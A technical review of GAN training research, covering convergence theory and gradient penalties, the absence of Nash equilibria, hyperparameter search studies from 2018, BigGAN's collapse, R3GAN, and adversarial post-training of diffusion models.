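The eigenvalues describe training near the equilibrium. *Local Stability and Performance of Simple Gradient Penalty mu-Wasserstein GAN* (2018) describes the penalised Dirac-GAN as globally convergent, which means it reaches the solution from any starting point. For general networks, Mescheder and colleagues proved only local convergence. If training with R1 or R2 starts close enough to an equilibrium and the learning rate is small enough, its distance from the equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

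The theorem assumes that some setting of the generator's weights reproduces the data distribution exactly, and that the discriminator can detect any deviation from it. It doesn't specify how close to the solution training must be for convergence to be guaranteed. Training starts from random weights, which produce output close to noise, and the theorem doesn't cover the progress from there to the region near the solution, where most of what people mean by a GAN getting better happens. R1 acts only on real images, so it may do little to restrain the discriminator's behaviour on fakes when training is far from the solution.

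When Mescheder and colleagues trained GANs on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, training without a penalty soon ended in mode collapse, while the R1 penalty kept it stable with little tuning. They report smaller gains on four simple two-dimensional data sets. There they tried two optimisers and four learning rates for each method, and three strengths for each penalty, and reported the best result. Each penalised method therefore had 24 combinations of settings, and the results on these data sets show how R1 performs after someone has found good ones.

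They explain that they used two-dimensional data because nobody had a measure that could reliably detect when training on high-dimensional data failed to converge. Without such a measure, a program supervising an unattended run can't tell convergence from cycling, so it can't stop the run at convergence or raise an alarm when cycling starts.

### Games without an equilibrium

The equilibrium that GAN training is meant to reach may not exist. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. In a GAN, this means that the discriminator can't raise V, and the generator can't lower it, while the other network stays the same.

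Farnia and Ozdaglar note in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) that an equilibrium exists if the generator can reproduce the training data exactly. But such a generator has only memorised its examples, which is of little use. Widely used designs restrict the generator in ways that prevent exact reproduction, so the usual guarantee of an equilibrium no longer applies.

Farnia and Ozdaglar's counterexample uses bell curves. In one dimension, the real data might have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, while the generator can move its own bell curve anywhere but can't make the standard deviation larger than 1. Its closest match is a curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Against that generator, the best discriminator gives high realness scores to numbers far from 0, because the real data are more spread out. If the discriminator then stays fixed, the generator does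 better by moving its whole curve far to one side. The discriminator would then mark that side as fake, and the generator would move again. The closest match therefore isn't an equilibrium, and Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that this game has none.

They prove similar results for several other GAN losses. They also give a case where the generator has too much spread instead of too little, and an equilibrium exists for two of these losses. So restricting a generator doesn't always remove the equilibrium.

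To test whether training reaches a Nash equilibrium, Farnia and Ozdaglar trained three standard GANs on handwritten digits and on celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator updates each. Then they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 updates. At an equilibrium, the generator couldn't have lowered its loss. In all six runs, however, the loss fell rapidly and the images lost their quality completely. BigGAN's generator collapsed in the same way when Brock and colleagues froze its discriminator.

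This result counts against the idea that the contest ends in a stable balance, since these generators made good images only as long as the discriminator kept responding. But the runs had produced usable images without reaching an equilibrium, so failing to reach one needn't ruin a GAN. Six runs with fairly small networks can't establish how common this is.

Farnia and Ozdaglar conclude that Nash equilibrium is the wrong target for a game in which the generator moves first and the discriminator responds. They propose a "proximal equilibrium" instead, which lets the discriminator adjust a little before the score counts:

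$$V^{\text{prox}}(G,D)=\max_{\tilde D}\;V(G,\tilde D)-\|\tilde D-D\|^2$$

The squared term penalizes large adjustments. In the bell-curve example, the generator would gain less by moving to one side, because the discriminator could start to correct for the move. For Wasserstein GANs, which measure how far the generated distribution would have to move to match the data, the best generator is provably always part of such an equilibrium. Good output is therefore again a point where training could settle, but training isn't guaranteed to reach it.

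Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, reach a more pessimistic result for a broad class of algorithms used in games where one player minimises what the other maximises. Some of these games have attractors, regions that draw the algorithm in, that contain no stationary points. Both gradients are zero at a stationary point, so an algorithm caught in such a region keeps moving and never reaches a candidate solution. Hsieh and colleagues call the resulting failures potentially "inescapable", and they found examples with only two parameters. These examples are almost bilinear games, in which the payoff is close to a simple product of the two players' parameters, much as in the Dirac-GAN. The theorems show that such attractors can exist, but they don't establish how often image GANs get caught in them.

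### Proofs from 2025 and 2026

Huang and colleagues (2025) extend the local guarantees to the paired loss, with a proof that closely follows that of Mescheder and colleagues. They also show that, without a penalty, training with the paired loss circles on the Dirac-GAN exactly as it does with the ordinary loss.

Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Annealed Training Scheme for Generative Adversarial Networks*, say that theories of GAN optimisation often make assumptions too strict to reflect real data. They build on a method that comes closer to the 2014 conditions. It constructs the generator as a series of small steps instead of adjusting all its weights at once. Each step moves the generated samples along the slope of the discriminator's score, which in theory reduces their distance from the real data. Wan and colleagues say this method can't readily be applied to the best current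 GANs, so they added one part of it, a weight that shrinks as training proceeds, to ordinary training. They report better images, but the theoretical result is for the stepwise method.

Nowinowski and Krawiec (2026) address the circling in *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*. Engineers commonly keep a running average of the generator's weights during training and use the averaged generator at the end. If the weights circle around a solution, their average lies closer to the centre than they do. This average usually doesn't affect training, but Nowinowski and Krawiec use it as a teacher. They add a penalty of strength $\alpha$ when the generator's image differs from the one the averaged generator produces from the same noise vector.

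They analyse this on the Dirac-GAN with infinitely small steps. The averaged parameter $\phi$ makes a third variable beside $\theta$ and $\psi$. With $\eta_G$, $\eta_D$ and $\eta_\phi$ as the rates at which the generator, the discriminator and the average change, and $c=f'(0)$, the eigenvalues solve

$$\lambda^3+(\eta_G\alpha+\eta_\phi)\lambda^2+\eta_D\eta_Gc^2\lambda+\eta_D\eta_G\eta_\phi c^2=0$$

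By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, a standard test for cubic equations, all roots have negative real parts if every coefficient is positive and the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the last one. Here the product exceeds it by $\eta_D\eta_G^2c^2\alpha$, which is positive whenever $\alpha$ is. So any amount of teaching turns the circle into an inward spiral. Unlike R1, teaching does this without penalising the discriminator's slope.

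The proof covers only this example, near its equilibrium and in continuous time. The support for image generators comes from experiments. On a set of face images, the method improved the FID of the ProjectedGAN generator from 3.90 to 3.15, and it matched the original model's score with about a third of the training. Nowinowski and Krawiec tried nine combinations of teaching strength and averaging speed on this generator, and all of them beat the original. With another generator, StyleNAT, the final FID got slightly worse, from 2.17 to 2.27. The proof holds for any positive $\alpha$, but in the experiments the researchers set it to 1 for two of the architectures, 0.25 for a third and 100 for a fourth.

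## How much tuning the measured runs needed

It would hardly matter whether a person or a program chose a GAN's settings if nearly every combination produced a good model. Three studies from 2018 measured how far real GANs were from that. Their results are dated, and researchers have since developed methods in response, such as Huang and colleagues' R3GAN. But the 2018 studies report failed runs and the spread between runs, at a time when authors often gave only their best score.

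### A hundred settings for each loss

Lucic and colleagues compared seven GAN losses. The original minimax loss and the non-saturating loss, in which the generator maximises $\log D(G(z))$, both come from the 2014 paper. LSGAN uses squared errors instead of logarithms. WGAN is the original Wasserstein GAN, and WGAN-GP adds a gradient penalty to it. DRAGAN applies a similar penalty around the real data. BEGAN's discriminator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. All the models except BEGAN used the same architecture, so differences in their results come mostly from the loss and its settings.

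The search had two stages. First, a program drew 100 random combinations of hyperparameters for each loss on each of four data sets. The learning rate ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01, and the discriminator got either one or five updates per generator update. The program also drew the optimiser's momentum (how far each update carries on in the direction of earlier ones) and any settings specific to the loss. In the second stage, the researchers trained the best combination for each loss and data set 50 more times, changing only the random seed, which determines the networks' initial weights. The first stage took 3,200 training runs and the second 1,600, including those for one generative model without a discriminator. Repeating all the experiments in the paper would take one graphics processor about 6.85 years.

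The table gives the average FID over the 50 seeds, with the standard deviation, for five of the seven losses.

| Loss | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | Celebrity faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original minimax | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
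| LSGAN | 7.8 ± 0.6 | 30.7 ± 2.2 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 53.9 ± 2.8 |
| WGAN | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |

For comparison, real test photographs from CIFAR-10 score about 5.2 against real training photographs, so none of these generators came close to matching the real data. No loss was best on every dataset. WGAN-GP had the best score of the seven on faces and the worst on digits.

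Most of the spreads are small, so once someone has found good settings, a new seed usually gives a similar result. LSGAN is the exception. On digits and on faces, its 50 runs included significant outliers, usually severe mode collapses or training failures, which the averages exclude. On CIFAR-10 its standard deviation was 47.5. A run one standard deviation better than LSGAN's average would score 39.6, far better than any other loss's average, so the spread probably comes from a group of very bad runs. The bad runs used the same data and settings as the good ones. Somebody who used LSGAN with the best known settings could still have ended up with a useless generator, and would have had to check the output to find out.

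The scores also depend on when the program measured the FID. It did so every five epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and kept the best value from each run, which simulates early stopping. A run that reached an FID of 58 after 40 epochs and then collapsed to 300 would count as 58. This selection needed no person, but it relied on the FID, which can mislead.

Lucic and colleagues' main conclusion was that most of the losses reach similar scores with enough search. To estimate what a smaller search would have found, they repeatedly drew subsets of their 100 runs and recorded the best FID in each. The effect of a larger search is easy to calculate in a simplified case. If a share $p$ of all settings is good, the chance that $k$ random tries include at least one good setting is

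$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If 5 percent of settings are good, 10 tries find at least one 40 percent of the time, and 100 tries do so 99 percent of the time. If 20 percent are good, 10 tries find one 89 percent of the time. A loss that tolerates more settings therefore needs less search, and a worse loss with a large budget can beat a better one with a small budget, as Lucic and colleagues observed. Not all the results were similar, though. On faces, the averages still ranged from 30.0 to 65.6 after 100 settings for every loss.

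The settings recommended by a method's inventors were no substitute for a search. Searching improved WGAN's score from 154.5 with its recommended settings to 55.2 on CIFAR-10, and from 97.9 to 41.3 on faces. This comparison is a little unfair because WGAN was not designed for the architecture in the study.

Tuning on one data set and reusing the findings on others takes less computation. Lucic and colleagues plotted the results for the clothing pictures and narrowed the ranges by hand. They kept learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001, fixed the momentum at 0.5 and allowed one discriminator update per generator update. Then they drew 50 settings from these ranges for each data set. The ranges carried over well for the non-saturating loss but less well for WGAN. So how much new tuning a new data set needs depends on the loss, even when the architecture stays the same.

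### Settings that carried over to other data

In *The GAN Landscape* (2018), the first version of their study of regularisation and normalisation, Kurach, Lucic and colleagues looked for methods that stabilise training across data sets. Regularisation adds a penalty to the loss, and normalisation rescales numbers inside the network. The researchers tested these methods on CIFAR-10, 30,000 celebrity faces and about three million photographs of bedrooms.

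They trained GANs with 24 combinations of settings from earlier papers, using five seeds for each. A program then proposed another 240 combinations using Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that predicts the scores of untried settings from the scores of those already tried. It proposed ten at a time, choosing each batch based on the previous batch's FIDs. Some of its settings beat the ones from the literature.

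Spectral normalisation gave the best evidence that settings can transfer between data sets. It divides each of the discriminator's weight matrices by its largest singular value, which limits how strongly any layer can stretch its input. In SNDCGAN, a fairly small network, one combination from the literature (spectral normalisation, a learning rate of 0.0002 and one discriminator update per generator update) came first on all three data sets among settings with at most one stabilising method. Its median FIDs were 26.66 on CIFAR-10, 31.14 on faces and 63.46 on bedrooms, while the best settings with no stabilising method scored 29.75, 66.42 and 180.36. Allowing a second method improved the score by less than half a point on CIFAR-10 and did not improve it on bedrooms. Someone who had tuned this network on CIFAR-10 could therefore have used the same settings on bedrooms.

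Good settings transferred between datasets for one network in the study, but not for a larger one, ResNet19. On faces, ResNet19 did best with layer normalisation, which rescales the activity of a whole layer for each image, and a learning rate of 0.0001. On bedrooms, it did best with spectral normalisation and a learning rate ten times as high. Even with those settings, the bedroom scores varied a lot across five seeds, with a median of 70.30 and a best of 48.88.

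The other methods were less reliable. A gradient penalty improved the images, but finding the right strength took a lot of computation, and the penalty roughly doubles the running time. Batch normalisation in the discriminator, which rescales activity using the whole batch of images, made results worse. Neither spectral normalisation nor the gradient penalty made training fully stable. Kurach and colleagues recommended the non-saturating loss with spectral normalisation as the default for a new data set when computation is limited.

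A list of hyperparameters also leaves out much that an implementer has to get right. Kurach and colleagues complain of an "embarrassingly large gap" between good and bad implementations of the same model. Papers often omit details such as how images were cropped. Differences in how researchers compute the FID can shift it by more than 10 percent. Even with the same initial weights and the same order of data, two runs can end with different scores, because some operations on graphics processors are not exactly repeatable. Turning off the optimisations that cause this can make training about ten times slower.

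Later attempts to repeat published results ran into the same difficulty. *StudioGAN* (2022) presents a library that reimplements 30 GANs, most of which match or beat their original scores. BigGAN on ImageNet got an FID of 8.35, against 8.7 in the original paper. But SAGAN, an earlier ImageNet model, scored 51.82 instead of 18.28. SNGAN, which differs from SAGAN only in some attention layers and the learning rate, scored almost the same as in its published results. The library's developers could not identify the cause. In their experience, even the order in which a program loads data onto the graphics processor can change the results considerably.

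BigGAN's scores on CIFAR-10 improved greatly after its inventors' own runs. Brock and colleagues used their ImageNet settings and got an FID of 14.73. A later paper reported 7.27, and *StudioGAN* reports 4.16. The improvement probably comes partly from different hyperparameters and partly from implementation details, so it is only a rough measure of the effect of retuning.

### BigGAN's collapse

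The first two studies used fairly small networks. Brock and colleagues enlarged their network step by step, and it collapsed sooner as it grew. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above it. Runs could last at most a million iterations, and the scores come from before the collapse.

| Change | Iterations before collapse | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 1,024 images | no collapse in 1,000,000 | 14.88 |
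| Batches of 2,048 images | 732,000 | 12.39 |
| Layers 50 percent wider | 295,000 | 9.54 |
| Layers share one encoding of the image's category | 185,000 | 9.18 |
| Noise goes directly into several layers | 152,000 | 8.73 |
| Penalty that makes the generator's filters less alike | 165,000 | 8.51 |

Only the first two collapses in this sequence follow an increase in scale. The fall from 295,000 to 152,000 iterations came from changes in design, which reduced the number of parameters from 173.5 to 158.3 million. The result for batches of 2,048 is also weaker than it looks, because it comes from one run, while the later rows average eight, and because bigger batches mean more images per iteration. Multiplying iterations by batch size gives about 1.5 billion images before that collapse, more than the 1.0 billion that the model with batches of 1,024 processed in its whole run. Widening the layers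 made collapse come earlier in both iterations and images, at about 600 million images. When Brock and colleagues made the layers of the final design narrower again, collapse came at 371,000 iterations and the FID rose from 8.51 to 10.48.

Nearly every step that brought collapse closer also improved image quality, so a researcher who wanted the best images had good reason to choose an unstable model and keep a checkpoint from just before it failed. That works for a published result, but the moment just before a collapse can be recognized only afterwards. The run therefore has to save checkpoints regularly, and a person or a program has to look back through them.

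Brock and colleagues could stop BigGAN's training from collapsing, but the images got worse. Adding the R1 penalty at its suggested strength, $\gamma=10$, prevented collapse but cut the Inception Score by 45 percent. This score rises when an image classifier recognises a clear object in each image and many kinds of object across the whole set. The stable model never scored above 55, hardly better than the 52.5 of the model that BigGAN was meant to improve on. With $\gamma=1$, the weakest penalty that prevented sudden collapse, the score still fell by 20 percent. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network during training, also made training stable and the images worse when they applied it to the discriminator.

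This trade-off was observed in BigGAN with the techniques of 2018. It doesn't contradict the R1 theorem, which doesn't cover image quality after a given amount of training.

Brock and colleagues also tested whether the growing singular values in the generator caused the collapse, by penalising large values and, separately, capping them directly. Both methods stopped the growth, but no combination of them stopped the collapse. One run with such a penalty collapsed after 125,000 iterations, compared with 200,000 in a typical run without it. A program that monitors these values may still give some warning of collapse.

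The discriminator had a different problem. It memorised the training images. It was right more than 98 percent of the time on the pictures it had trained on, but only 50 to 55 percent of the time, no better than guessing, on real ImageNet pictures from a validation set it had never seen. So it had not learned a standard for real photographs that it could apply to new ones. Its feedback still trained the generator to make good images. Brock and colleagues thought the memorisation acceptable, since the discriminator's job is to pass on information about the training data. They compared generated images with the most similar training images and found clear differences, which suggests that the generator wasn't simply copying.

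Memorisation might explain part of the instability. A discriminator that classifies all the real images correctly and confidently gets no gradient from them. Its updates then come only from fakes, which all push its scores in the same direction. Eventually it misjudges many real images at once and receives a large, sudden correction. Brock and colleagues saw spikes in the discriminator's singular values that fit this account, but the remedies based on it didn't work. Using a smaller discriminator or adding dropout made training worse. With the Wasserstein loss, which keeps providing a gradient, the models trained stably for only a few thousand iterations.

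One result fits the memorisation account better. The same designs stayed stable for many hundreds of thousands of iterations on a collection of 292 million images. With two discriminator updates per iteration, 152,000 iterations go through that collection about twice but through ImageNet several hundred times, so the discriminator has much less opportunity to memorise the larger collection. However, the two collections also differ in other ways, and Brock and colleagues concluded only that more data may partly relieve the problem.

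In experiments on a smaller version of ImageNet, *ContraGAN* (2020) tracks both kinds of warning sign: the discriminator's singular values and the gap between its accuracy on training and validation images. In an older model, ProjGAN, the gap widened rapidly and collapse came earlier than in ContraGAN. A rise in validation accuracy could also indicate collapse. A program can monitor all of these numbers, but in 2018 nobody had a reliable rule for what it should do next.

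### Who has to do the tuning

Most of the tuning in Lucic and colleagues' study was automated. A program drew settings at random, trained the networks, scored them and kept the best. Because most settings fail, GANs need a search for good ones, but a human doesn't have to do it. The need for tuning therefore doesn't show that GANs depended on experts or weren't autonomous. Lucic and colleagues also tried Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings, and its scores were comparable to those from random search.

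People decided where to search. The wide range for the learning rate covers three powers of ten. If they had known nothing about good values and had the program draw from nine powers of ten, about two thirds of its runs would have fallen outside that range. The narrower ranges, which people chose after looking at plots, made a bigger difference. Only about one in six of the original random draws would have met both the new limits on the learning rate and the fixed number of discriminator updates. The knowledge behind these choices is easy to overlook because it takes up one line in a table of settings.

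People also chose what counted as a good result. In one experiment, Lucic and colleagues used images of grey triangles instead of photographs, because a program can calculate how far any image is from being a triangle. It can then measure what share of the generated images are close to real triangles and what share of real triangles the generator can reproduce. BEGAN did poorly on a combination of these two measures, but it had the second-best FID of the seven losses on celebrity faces. The same automatic search can therefore lead to different methods depending on the measure people choose.

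Finally, people set the budget, which matters more as models grow. BigGAN ran on at least 128 cores of Google's specialised processors, usually for 24 to 48 hours. Trying 100 random settings at the low end of those figures would take about 35 core-years for one loss on one data set. Brock and colleagues used expert judgement partly to avoid a search that large. They tested a grid of 49 pairs of learning rates, but only with smaller batches. For the large batches, they tried halving and doubling the rates and kept the halved ones. They also list eleven changes to the design or training that didn't help, from larger filters to a different kind of normalisation.

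Because their search was so limited, Brock and colleagues can't rule out that some untried setting would have given BigGAN both stability and quality. Their attempts to rescue failing runs suggest that a standard search could miss such a setting if it involved changing the learning rate during training. Doubling the learning rates late in training made BigGAN collapse at once, but the same rates didn't normally cause instability when used from the start. Whether a setting is safe can thus depend on how far training has got. Lucic and colleagues' program chose one learning rate per run and kept it until the end, so it couldn't have found a schedule that changes the rate at the right time.

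## Can better methods or automatic search replace the human tuner?

A GAN would no longer need a human tuner if better methods made nearly every reasonable setting work, or if a program could find good settings and repair failed runs by itself. Researchers have made progress on both since the tuning studies of 2018. But the teams behind the best recent results still chose many settings themselves, and one team intervened repeatedly during training.

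### What R3GAN's loss repairs

R3GAN is the best-known attempt to make tuning tricks unnecessary. In its paired loss, $D$ is a raw score that can be any number, with high scores for images that look real. In practice the discriminator and the generator minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_D=\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left[-\log\sigma\big(D(x)-D(G(z))\big)\right],\qquad \mathcal{L}_G=\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left[-\log\sigma\big(D(G(z))-D(x)\big)\right]$$

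where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Only the gap between the two scores matters.

If a real image scores 5 and a fake scores 1, the slope of the ordinary non-saturating loss, $-\log\sigma(D(G(z)))$, with respect to the fake's score has size $1-\sigma(1)$, about 0.27. The slope of the paired loss has size $1-\sigma(-4)$, about 0.98, so the generator receives a training signal more than three times as strong.

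The paired loss also removes the single boundary, so a generator can no longer drop modes by pushing every fake across it at the same spot. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found exponentially many bad local minima of this kind in the ordinary loss and none in the paired loss. With the paired loss, some path therefore leads from any starting point to the solution without the loss ever rising. Gradient descent may still fail to follow that path, so R3GAN adds the gradient penalties R1 and R2.

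Huang and colleagues tested each part on StackedMNIST, a data set of stacked handwritten digits with 1,000 equally common combinations. A separate classifier identifies the digits in the generated images, so a program can count how many combinations the generator produces. With R1 alone, training soon diverged under both the ordinary and the paired loss, and varying $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 100 didn't help. In each failed run, the slope of the discriminator's score on generated images exploded. With R1 and R2 together, training was stable under both losses, but the generator produced only 693 combinations with the ordinary loss and all 1,000 with the paired loss. Its output was also more even with the paired loss, with a KL divergence from a uniform distribution of 0.078, compared with 0.927 for the ordinary loss.

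R2 fixed the instability, and the paired loss restored the missing variety. But in another of their experiments, a stripped-down StyleGAN2 trained stably on photographs of faces with R1 alone. An engineer can't tell from the local convergence theorem whether R1 will be enough for new data.

### Where the better score came from

On FFHQ-256, a set of 256-by-256-pixel face photographs, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. Huang and colleagues also trained intermediate versions, each until the discriminator had seen five million real images. StyleGAN2 scored 7.52 under these conditions. Removing its special features raised the FID to 12.46, the new loss lowered it to 11.65, and a modern architecture lowered it to 7.05.

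The loss therefore accounts for about 0.8 of the 5.4 points gained after the stripping, and the architecture for the rest. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made it possible to modernise the architecture. That may be right, but the series doesn't test it, because it has no version with the new architecture and the old loss. With equal training, R3GAN led StyleGAN2 by about half a point. The score of 2.75 came from a run of 200 million images, with hyperparameters and a schedule the researchers had tuned for this model.

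Some of the architectural choices were simple, such as removing normalisation layers, but others came from trial and error. Huang and colleagues tried three smoother activation functions, and all three made the FID worse. They suggested a possible reason for two of the failures, but it doesn't apply to the third, which they left unexplained. They also tried adding group normalisation, which improved neither the FID nor stability, and enlarging the low-resolution layers, which mostly sped up overfitting. People who use R3GAN benefit from this search without having to repeat it.

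### The settings that remain

Huang and colleagues call specific tricks unnecessary, including a statistic that StyleGAN2 computes over each batch and a method of rescaling weights during training. R3GAN works without these, but it still has hyperparameters, and some of them differ greatly between data sets.

| Data set | Image width | $\gamma$, start to end | Half-life of generator average (million images) | Final augmentation probability |
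|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackedMNIST | 32 | 1 to 0.1 | 0.5 | no augmentation |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 0.05 to 0.005 | 5 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet | 32 | 0.5 to 0.05 | 50 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 64 | 1 to 0.1 | 50 | 0.4 |
| FFHQ faces | 64 | 2 to 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| FFHQ faces | 256 | 150 to 15 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The penalty strength $\gamma$ is 3,000 times as large for the big face images as for CIFAR-10. Larger images explain part of this, but they have only 64 times as many pixels. CIFAR-10 and the small version of ImageNet have images of the same size, yet their values differ by a factor of ten, so no simple formula based on image size would have produced this column. Huang and colleagues don't report how R3GAN performs with a $\gamma$ taken from another data set, so the table doesn't show how much a wrong choice would harm performance.

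Other settings did carry over between data sets. The learning rate follows the same schedule on every data set except StackedMNIST, where it stays constant, and one of the optimiser's settings follows the same schedule on all of them. This is an improvement on the 2018 studies, in which the learning rate was one of the main settings to search for. Someone applying R3GAN to new data can probably keep these schedules and concentrate on tuning $\gamma$, the averaging and the augmentation.

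Huang and colleagues change five settings early in training: the learning rate, $\gamma$, the optimiser's memory for the size of past gradients, the half-life of the generator average, and the probability of augmentation. They start with a large $\gamma$ because the generated images are at first far from the real ones, and a large $\gamma$ smooths both distributions, which makes learning easier. Gradients also change quickly at first, so the optimiser's memory should be short. Augmentation isn't needed until the discriminator begins to overfit, so its probability starts at zero. A random search that holds each setting constant, like the one in Lucic and colleagues' study, could not have found such a schedule.

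Some apparently minor choices broke training altogether:

- Storing numbers in the FP16 format crippled the model, while BFloat16, a different 16-bit format, caused no trouble.
- Raising the optimiser's memory setting to 0.999, a common value in other kinds of machine learning, made the ImageNet models unstable.
- Applying the gradient penalties only once every eight batches, a shortcut that StyleGAN2 uses to save computation, made the FID slightly worse on photographs. On StackedMNIST and several two-dimensional data sets, training failed to converge at all.

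StackedMNIST is a simpler data set than photographs of faces, so the last result suggests that a method that works on hard data may not work on easy data.

The main claim for R3GAN is that it trains reliably, but Huang and colleagues published no repeated runs to show how reliably. They say each experiment takes days or weeks and they lacked the computing time. The large face model took about three weeks on eight graphics processors, and training on ImageNet took about 5,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. When Lucic and colleagues ran LSGAN 50 times with identical settings, some runs were useless, so one good run doesn't show that a method is reliable. R3GAN may well be much steadier than LSGAN, but its published scores can't show that. Huang and colleagues also hadn't tested it on high-resolution ImageNet or on generating images from text.

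### One-step video from a diffusion model

Most large image and video generators are now diffusion models, which produce their output in many slow steps. Adversarial training can reduce these steps to one. In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this with a generator and a discriminator of about eight billion parameters each, which they believe may make it one of the largest GANs ever reported. It produces two seconds of high-definition video in one step.

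At first, training the diffusion model directly against a discriminator led to collapse. The researchers then taught the generator to imitate the many-step model in one step before starting adversarial training. The imitation was very blurry, but it was a workable starting point. This fits the theory, which guarantees convergence only near the solution, though nobody has shown that the blurry model was near enough for the theorem to apply.

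The discriminator caused a second collapse. Lin and colleagues built it from the same diffusion model, which takes a time value indicating how much noise an image contains. They first set this value to zero, which seems natural because the discriminator judges clean images, but the diffusion model had learned nothing useful for that case, and training collapsed. They then drew a random time value for each training example.

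They also needed the R1 penalty, which had a known benefit but was impractical at this scale. R1 requires the gradient of a gradient, and the software that spreads large transformers across many processors couldn't compute it. Lin and colleagues replaced it with

$$\mathcal{L}_{aR1}=\left\|D(x)-D(x+n)\right\|^2$$

where $n$ is random noise with a small variance $s$. For small noise, $D(x+n)-D(x)$ is approximately the noise multiplied by the slope of the discriminator, so the average of the squared difference is about $s\,\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2$. The penalty thus discourages steep slopes without computing them. Without it, the discriminator's loss quickly fell to zero and the generator produced plates of colour.

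The researchers gave this penalty a weight of 100 and set $s$ to 0.01 for images and 0.1 for video. Its effective strength, the weight times the variance, was therefore about 1 for images and 10 for video. They also changed the distribution of the random time values and lowered the learning rate when they moved to video.

The adversarial stage was short. For images, Lin and colleagues kept the averaged generator after 350 updates because quality began to degrade after that. By then the generator had trained on about 3.2 million images, in batches of 9,062. They then trained the video model for 300 updates on 1,024 H100 processors. So even this stabilised training improved the model for only a limited time, and somebody had to notice when to stop.

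In comparisons by human raters, the one-step image model beat its 25-step original on visual fidelity, with a preference score of +37.2 percent on a scale from −100 to +100. It lost on the structure of objects and bodies, at −13.1 percent, and on following the text prompt, at −8.1 percent. The video model's structure score was lower still, at −38.5 percent. Lin and colleagues suspect that a one-step generator lacks the capacity to switch sharply between different kinds of content, a limit that more careful tuning wouldn't fix.

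*SeedVR2* (2025) later adapted the recipe to restore damaged or low-quality video in a single step. It made further changes to the loss to improve stability, so the approximated penalty had not removed the need for such changes.

### Giving the generator a single target

Training a large transformer GAN from scratch is harder than post-training, which starts from a model that can already make images. Hyun and colleagues managed it with a transformer that works on compressed images, and kept it stable by lowering the learning rate as the layers got wider. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Flow Models* that this model still used a non-standard transformer and relied on features from a separate pretrained network. When they tried a standard transformer with the paired loss and both gradient penalties, training diverged.

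One proposed explanation for part of the difficulty is that many different generators can be perfect. Suppose the noise is either −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the data are −2 and 2. One generator could turn −1 into −2 and 1 into 2, while another turns −1 into 2 and 1 into −2. Both match the data exactly, so the discriminator's feedback doesn't favor either, and the generator can keep drifting between possible assignments during training.

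Their remedy adds a cost for moving the noise far:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ot}}=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\frac{1}{n}\|G(z)-z\|^2\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of values in an image. The noise has to contain the same number of values. In the example, each number moves a distance of 1 under the first assignment, so the average cost is 1. Under the second it moves a distance of 3, at a cost of 9. The added term, called an optimal transport loss, therefore favours the first assignment. Theory guarantees that a unique cheapest assignment exists when the noise follows a normal distribution.

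The cure has a setting of its own, because the cheapest generator of all leaves the noise unchanged. A person has to give the transport loss enough weight to stop the drift but not so much that the output remains noise. Lin and colleagues tried four weights with three strengths of the gradient penalty, training each combination twice for 20 passes through ImageNet:

| Penalty strength | Transport weight 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
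|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 178 | 60 | 70 | 178 |
| 0.25 | 175 | 55 | 54 | 157 |
| 0.5 | 172 | 74 | 58 | 62 |

The numbers are average FIDs. Without the transport loss, training failed at every penalty strength. Weights of 0.1 and 0.2 worked with every penalty strength, while 0.5 worked only with the strongest. The middle entry in the last column comes from runs that differed widely, with a reported variation of 62 points.

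The best weight also changes during training. After 100 passes, a constant weight of 0.2 gave an FID of 29.4, while lowering it gradually to 0.01 gave 8.51. A search over constant weights would have missed most of this gain.

### Repairs in the middle of a run

Lin and colleagues trained their largest standard one-step model in four stages, with different settings in each.

| Main change | Learning rate | Last epoch | FID |
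|---|---|---|---|
| Transport weight falls from 0.2 to 0.005 | 0.0001 | 90 | 5.88 |
| Program replaces the generator with its running average after every epoch | 0.00008 | 110 | 4.81 |
| Researchers also reload an earlier discriminator | 0.00003 | 120 | 3.98 |
| An image classifier guides the generator | 0.00005 | 125 | 2.38 |

Replacing the generator with its average brings it closer to the centre of the oscillation between the two networks. Lin and colleagues first did this when the averaged model stopped improving, and the program then repeated it after every epoch. Reloading an older, weaker discriminator restores the generator's gradient when the current discriminator has become too good.

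The researchers reloaded the discriminator by hand. They tested a few checkpoints from different epochs, continued with one, and repeated this only when training stalled. They write that the resulting pattern of settings could probably be scheduled automatically, but they left that to future work. Such a schedule would need a way to detect stalls, because the timing varied between models. The first stage lasted 150 epochs for the smallest model, 100 for the next and 85 for the one after that.

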